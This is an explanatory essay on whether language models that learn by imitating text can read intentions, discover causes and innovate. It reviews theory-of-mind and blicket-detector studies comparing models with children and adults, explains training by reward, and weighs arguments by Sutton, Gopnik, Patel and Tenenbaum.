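Understanding a speaker often means working out what he implies but doesn't say. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* with 600 short exchanges. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the implied answer is no. People interpreted about 86% of the replies correctly. Models with only pretraining did slightly better than guessing, but GPT-4 did about as well as people when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

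Post-training on instructions made a large difference to how well the models interpreted hints. They may have learned this skill during post-training, or they may have learned it during pretraining and post-training led them to use it when answering questions. The second explanation is plausible, because post-training involves much less text than pretraining and the models did well on kinds of hint that post-training hadn't specifically covered. But these results only weakly support the idea that models can learn to interpret hints from prediction alone.

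*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints, and stories about lies and misunderstandings. In one hint, a man late for an interview tells his wife that the shirt he wants to wear is very creased, and the model had to recognise that he would like her to iron it.

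GPT-4 did badly on stories about faux pas. In one, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, the model tended to answer that the story didn't provide enough information. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it correctly answered that she didn't know. So it could make the inference but tended not to commit to it, perhaps because its post-training had discouraged guessing. Llama 2, an older open model, seemed to beat people on faux pas, but further tests showed that its score was misleading too, because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things even when they did.

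### Using what someone believes

Answering a question about a belief is easier than taking that belief into account without a reminder. Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) tested both in *SimpleToM*. In one story, a tin of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and a shopper picks it up and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that she didn't know about the mould, but it correctly predicted only about half the time whether she would pay for the crisps or complain. Models that reasoned at length before answering did considerably better.

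Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*. They say a model has literal theory of mind if it can predict what somebody will do, and functional theory of mind if it can adapt to that person. A model playing rock, paper, scissors against someone who always chose rock could often predict the next rock but didn't consistently choose paper. That would be a strange failure in a person, so we learn less from testing only prediction in a model than in a child.

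In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues asked people and models to persuade a partner to choose a particular policy by revealing some facts and not others. To succeed, they had to find out what the partner knew and wanted. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview by 11 percentage points. When the researchers gave this information to both people and the model, the model did better. It could plan around what the partner knew and wanted but was worse at thinking to ask.

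Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* that researchers disagree partly because some want to know whether models behave as people do, while others want to know whether models arrive at their answers in the same way. Newer tests are designed to leave less room for shortcuts. *OmniToM* (2026) has models spell out who believes what, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) requires them to change someone's beliefs by acting instead of talking. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1-preview are now old models, so their failures are poor evidence of a lasting limit, but they do show that a model can be good at one use of intention-reading and bad at another.

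### Inferring, sharing and having intentions

Working out what someone intends is only part of what children do with other people. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello (2006) played two-player games with toddlers and young chimpanzees, such as bouncing a block on a trampoline that each player held by one side. When the adult suddenly stopped, all the children tried at least once to get him to carry on, but none of the chimpanzees did. Chimpanzees can often tell what someone is trying to do, so Tomasello thinks the difference is that children share intentions, meaning that they treat the game as something "we" are doing.

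In *Early Social Cognition in Three Cultural Contexts*, Callaghan, Moll and colleagues (2011) studied children in rural Canada, Peru and India. They tested one-year-olds' understanding of other people's intentions separately from their participation in shared activities. The children's understanding was mostly similar in all three places, so it doesn't seem to depend on a Western upbringing.

Children also have things they want to tell people. In experiments by Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues (2006), an adult lost track of an object she had been using and began to look around. Infants of 12 and 18 months noticed that she needed to know where it was and pointed to it to let her know, even though they didn't want it.

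During pretraining, a text-only model doesn't play games with anyone and has nothing it needs to tell the author of the text it predicts. Post-training makes it produce replies that people find helpful, which may or may not amount to having a goal of its own. If a speaker must want to communicate something in order to mean it, one could doubt that a chatbot's "I'm sorry" is an apology. Some philosophers also hold that referring to something with a word requires intending to use the word as other people do, and one could doubt that the model has that intention.

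But the argument from imitation is about whether a model understands what people write, and for that it needs only to infer their intentions. A hotel guest who overhears a quarrel through the wall can understand that one person wants to leave and the other is begging her to stay, even though he isn't taking part and has nothing to say to either of them. A historian can work out that a dead king's polite letter was a threat.

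Tomasello could reply that the guest and the historian learned to interpret people by doing things with them as children, and that nobody could learn this without taking part. That may be true of children, but the evidence is against it as a general claim. Systems that learned mainly from text can follow hints, irony and false beliefs in many of the cases researchers have tried. Their mistakes suggest that what they learned is uneven. They failed on the transparent bag but not on the creased shirt, and they should have failed on both if they couldn't get beyond the surface of what people write.

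## Testing whether learning without acting on the world matters

A reader can understand what an author meant and still not know whether it is true. A toddler who hears that ice floats can drop some in her bath to check, but a model in pretraining can only read what people have written about ice. Some critics think this inability to test claims is the real reason language models can't do more than mimic.

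### Two versions of the objection

In Sutton's version, which he gave in his interview with Patel, a learner with a model of the world can predict what will happen, whereas a language model can predict only what a person would say. Someone who learns from experience compares what they expected with what actually happens, and adjusts. Sutton calls this standard of correctness "ground truth". He thinks a language model has none, because it gets no feedback on whether a reply was right and doesn't change when the user's answer is surprising. He also thinks a learner needs a goal, because without one no action is better than any other. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

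His contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people often write down what happened. The next entry in a ship's log depends on the next day's weather as well as on the captain, so a model that predicts the log well has to predict some weather. But if the captain recorded the wind incorrectly, training rewards the model for predicting the mistake.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned with where knowledge comes from. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish transmission, which aims to copy ideas faithfully whether or not they are true, from truth-seeking, which tests ideas against the world and revises them, as in perception or science. They describe language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that helps people pass on what they already know.

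In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) presents her view through stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. An article from the John Templeton Foundation explains her use of the stone soup story. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and the soup turns out well because the villagers add carrots, onions and chicken. The villagers stand for the millions of people whose writing, labels and ratings go into a language model.

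### How acting reveals causes

A barometer's needle drops before a storm, so someone who only watched might conclude that the needle causes storms. Pushing the needle down by hand would soon show them that it doesn't. Acting on one thing at a time is a good way to separate causes from things that merely happen together.

Babies seem to explore in a similar way. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration* (2015), Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed some 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a wall. Others saw the wall stop the ball. The infants who had seen the impossible event learned more readily that the ball made a particular sound, and they spent more time on the ball when given a choice between it and a new toy. How infants handled a toy depended on what had surprised them. They tended to bang a ball that had seemed to pass through a wall and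 to drop a toy that had seemed to float in mid-air.

By preschool age, children can design simple experiments. In *Where Science Starts* (2011), Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz gave children a toy that switched on when certain beads touched it. Some children learned that every bead worked, and others that only some did. They then received two beads joined together. The children who knew that some beads didn't work were much more likely to pull the pair apart and test each bead. When the beads couldn't be separated, some of these children stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the toy, without being shown how. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable things are when they choose what to try.

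But a written record of an experiment can also show what causes what. If a girl writes that she pushed the barometer's needle down and the sky stayed blue, her readers can learn, as she did, that moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Imitation can even teach a learner to experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to imitate an expert who first experimented to find out what affected what, then used the results to reach a goal. In new situations where they could act, the networks ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data.

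### What children take on trust

Children don't test most of what they know. In *Trust in Testimony*, Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig (2006) point out that children learn from other people that the Earth is round and that thinking depends on the brain. No four-year-old could check either claim, and the ground she sees looks flat.

Young children can trust what they are told over what they find for themselves. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010) had an adult repeatedly mislead three-year-olds about where a sticker was. When she told them where to look, many kept believing her, although they found the place empty each time. When she silently marked the wrong place with an arrow instead, children soon learned to look elsewhere.

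Children are somewhat selective about whom they trust. In an experiment by Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Harris (2004), one adult named familiar objects correctly and another got them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. Three- and four-year-olds who noticed the difference preferred to learn the name of a new object from the adult who had been right. The children were checking the speakers against what they already knew. A language model can compare one text with another in much the same way, but it can't check a text by going to look at the object described.

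Trust can also reduce exploration. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy that could do several things. Children who were deliberately taught that it squeaked played with it less and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw an adult make it squeak by accident. The children who were taught seemed to assume that a teacher would have mentioned anything else worth knowing.

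A child who has only been told that the Earth is round can still understand it well enough to ask why people in Australia don't fall off. Her own experience of falling helps her ask the question, but she hasn't tested the claim. So people don't have to test each thing themselves to understand it, though it may matter that somebody has tested it.

### People who can hardly act

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and children with one form of it can sit but never walk unaided. Sieratzki and Woll (2002), in *Toddling into Language*, reported that these children's early language was advanced for their age, whereas it should lag if children had to explore the world physically to understand language. The children could still look where they liked, use their hands a little and ask adults to fetch things, so they weren't learning by observation alone. The boy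 Lenneberg described, who understood English but couldn't articulate words, is a similar partial case, and nobody has studied a child who couldn't affect the world at all.

Acting seems essential for some abilities. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one kitten in each pair walked around a striped drum and pulled the other along in a small carriage. Both kittens saw much the same things. The kitten that had walked later put out its paws when someone lowered it towards a table, and avoided what looked like a steep drop. The kitten that had been pulled did neither until it had spent some time moving freely. It had needed practice to connect what it saw with how it moved. A cat needs that practice to climb, but a reader can follow a sentence about climbing without it.

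### Choosing an unusual tool

Yiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a stove, and a teapot with a round bottom. The teapot is the right answer because someone can trace around it. The researchers also asked which object went best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler, because people associate the two. They regard the first question as a test of innovation and the second as a test of imitation.

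| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged three to seven | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. It must have favored the wrong objects, as one would expect if it relied on which words go together. GPT-4 clearly wasn't limited to such associations. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough to discover new uses for tools. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, object that GPT-4's scores were closer to the children's than the children's were to the adults', yet nobody concluded that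 the children couldn't innovate.

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and added a second tempting wrong answer to each. In one problem, a saucepan was a better choice than a screwdriver for hammering in a nail. When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, less than a percentage point below the average for 100 adults. Without that instruction, it scored at least 12 points below the adults' average. So models from one year later had nearly closed the gap with adults on choosing a tool, a task that seems to call for experience of handling things. The children also chose from a list, which is easier than noticing a teapot in a kitchen and thinking of tracing it.

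### Working out what makes a machine light up

For their second test, Yiu and colleagues used a blicket detector, a machine that Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Because blickets are invented, nobody can know in advance which objects are blickets. Four-year-olds who could play freely with a virtual version worked out which ones were and used them to turn on the machine.

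The researchers described the children's tests to several language models, including ChatGPT and LaMDA, and asked what made the machine work. The models didn't work out the rule, although the article gives no scores for them. They were also at a disadvantage that Yiu and colleagues don't discuss, because they had to learn from tests the children had chosen to answer their own questions.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, a study with Gopnik among its authors, let newer models choose their own tests. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants would be less likely to recognise the task. There were four objects, which can form 16 possible sets of nexioms, and two possible rules. Either any nexiom would switch the machine on, or it needed all of them at once. So there were 32 possible explanations, and the researchers measured how useful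 each test was by how many it ruled out:

information gained = log₂ (explanations still possible before the test / explanations still possible after it)

A test that reduces 32 explanations to 16 provides one bit, and a test that rules nothing out provides none.

When any one nexiom was enough, gpt-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, identified both the rule and the right objects in all 24 trials, compared with 48 of 51 adults. When the machine needed all the nexioms, gpt-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials and 34 of 51 adults succeeded. In this harder version, gpt-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful trials, and the successful adults averaged 11.2. Other models did much worse. In the same version, deepseek-reasoner failed 16 of 24 trials and deepseek-chat failed 23. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models scored below the best people, but they had picked those people for their perfect scores,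 so no model could have beaten them.

Most of the models were much better at the "any" rule than the "all" rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier research that found the same bias in models, and notes that adults share it while young children don't. The 2026 experiment didn't include children, so it can't show whether gpt-5 would match a four-year-old. Still, Gopnik's description of large models as "terrible" at thinking of something new, reported in the John Templeton Foundation's article, no longer fits all of them.

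The experiment also found that running their own tests helped people a great deal, though many succeeded without doing so. In the harder version, 69% of adults who tested objects themselves identified exactly the right ones, compared with 45% of those who only watched another person's tests. Others proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them got it right, not far above the 6% expected from random guessing. Perhaps it confused them to propose one test and see the results of another.

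### How training by reward works

After pretraining, a model like gpt-5 also practises on problems and learns from its results. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model writes eight attempts with working, which differ because software picks tokens partly by chance. A program compares each answer with 408 and scores it 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below.

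Training makes every token in the two better attempts a little more likely and every token in the other six a little less likely. In simplified form, this is the method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

loss = −average over attempts of [(score − average score) × log (probability the model gave to the attempt)]

The logarithm also appears in pretraining, but here the model writes the text itself, and the score determines whether training makes that text more or less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to multiply. If splitting 24 into 20 and 4 often leads to the right answer, training makes the model do it more often.

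*REASONING GYM* (2025) is a collection of such problems with automatic checkers, including blicket puzzles. In one, a yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder switch on the light together, but neither has been tried alone. If asked whether the cylinder would switch on the light by itself, a model should answer "undetermined". Some models may therefore have practised tasks very similar to the one Samiei and colleagues used, which makes it even harder to attribute gpt-5's success to reading alone.

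Some tasks, such as writing a kind letter, have to be scored using human ratings. People can't rate millions of attempts, so companies usually train a second network to predict the human ratings and use its predictions as scores.

### How far reward changes the premise

Language models also train by reward, so imitating people's text is only part of how they learn. Training reinforces the steps in a successful attempt even if nobody has ever written them. Reward also gives the model two things that Sutton said it lacked, a goal and a way to be wrong. He accepts this for mathematics, and told Patel that a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

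But people still choose the problems and write the checkers. If the reward comes from a network that predicts human ratings, the model is rewarded for what people like. This brings back the original difficulty, since people may like a confident mistake. The feedback is also sparse. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, notes that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive only about one bit of feedback, indicating whether it succeeded. A toddler who drops a cup gets more feedback from a single action, because she sees the cup fall, hears it break and watches the milk spread.

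Patel also argues that imitation and reward learning aren't really separate, because next-token prediction is reward learning in which each attempt is one token long. The mathematics largely supports him. Suppose a model picks a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the author's and 0 if it doesn't. Its average reward is the probability it gives to the author's token. Pretraining raises the logarithm of that probability, so both methods push the model's weights in the same direction, by different amounts. The practical difference is that pretraining shows the model the right token even if it would never have guessed it. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.01 would need about 100 tries on average to find it by trial and error.

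This doesn't answer Sutton's objection to the source of the reward, because matching the author's word is still matching what somebody said. Patel accepts that, but thinks it matters more whether imitation prepares a model to learn from ground truth later. It might, because under the formula for training by reward, if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Pretraining makes it likely that at least a few attempts succeed, and Patel points out that nobody knows how to train a model to solve olympiad problems by reward from scratch.

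Sutton compares this with two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo started by learning from human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. He takes this as a sign that human knowledge limits systems in the long run. But AlphaGo was already better than any person, so a system that begins by imitating people can surpass them.

### Mathematical discoveries

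Mathematics now provides much stronger evidence on this point. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

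Another result from that month is even harder to explain as mimicry. 3-SAT is the problem of setting switches so that every condition on a long list holds, where each condition concerns three of the switches. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases multiplies by at least some fixed factor with every added switch. Researchers had relied on this hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it by finding a faster method. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method without human input. A system that could only write what experts were likely to say would have written that such a method was unlikely.

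These discoveries refute the claim that systems built on language models can't innovate. They don't show what text prediction can achieve alone, because OpenAI also trains its reasoning models by reward, and a proof can be checked while a system is searching for it. To isolate the contribution of prediction, researchers would have to test the same model from before its training by reward, on the same problems and with the same amount of computation. Yiu and colleagues could still be right, since they concluded only that machines may need more than language and images. They also expected systems that learn by reward to come closer to truth-seeking.

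Sutton has a different reason for caution. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, with his former student Khurram Javed, he said that in mathematics and board games we already know the rules that lead from one step to the next. In the physical world, a learner has to discover them. A cook can't prove that a sauce will thicken and has to heat it to find out. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that a system can learn how unfamiliar things behave.

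Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, is struck by how uneven the models' abilities are. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he notes that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard American school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for eight- and nine-year-olds. He argues that intelligence starts with an inborn ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it, and that language later makes this ability far more powerful. Even a mouse has this ability, though it has no language and its brain is about a thousand times smaller than ours.

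The mouse is good evidence that acting well doesn't depend on language, but Tenenbaum's argument also requires that understanding language depends on being able to act. The uneven scores show that GPT-5.2 acquired its abilities in a different order from a child, and perhaps less securely, but they don't rule out that it understood some of the problems it solved.

### Learning after release

Sutton's remaining complaint is that language models stop learning once people start using them, because their weights no longer change. He and Javed think this can't work in the long run, because the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client likes. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by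 watching their feet.

There are exceptions, such as the company Cursor, which Javed says uses data from many users at once to update the model that suggests code to programmers. Updating a model from one person's experience is harder, because training on a new example can damage what the model has already learned. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Sutton believes it can be prevented by letting some weights change quickly while protecting the rest.

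A model can still adjust to what happens within a conversation. In the nexiom experiment, gpt-5 used the result of each test to choose the next one and work out the rule, even though its weights stayed the same. Patel compares this to human learning on a short timescale. But the model will start the next conversation without those results unless someone saves them and gives them back to it.

This is a serious limitation for a worker, but Henry Molaison had something like it and still understood English. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed part of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events, although he could still improve at some skills with practice. *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957), by William Scoville and Brenda Milner, describes his case. He could follow a conversation and answer sensibly,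 using the English he had learned long before the operation, but soon afterwards he wouldn't remember the conversation.
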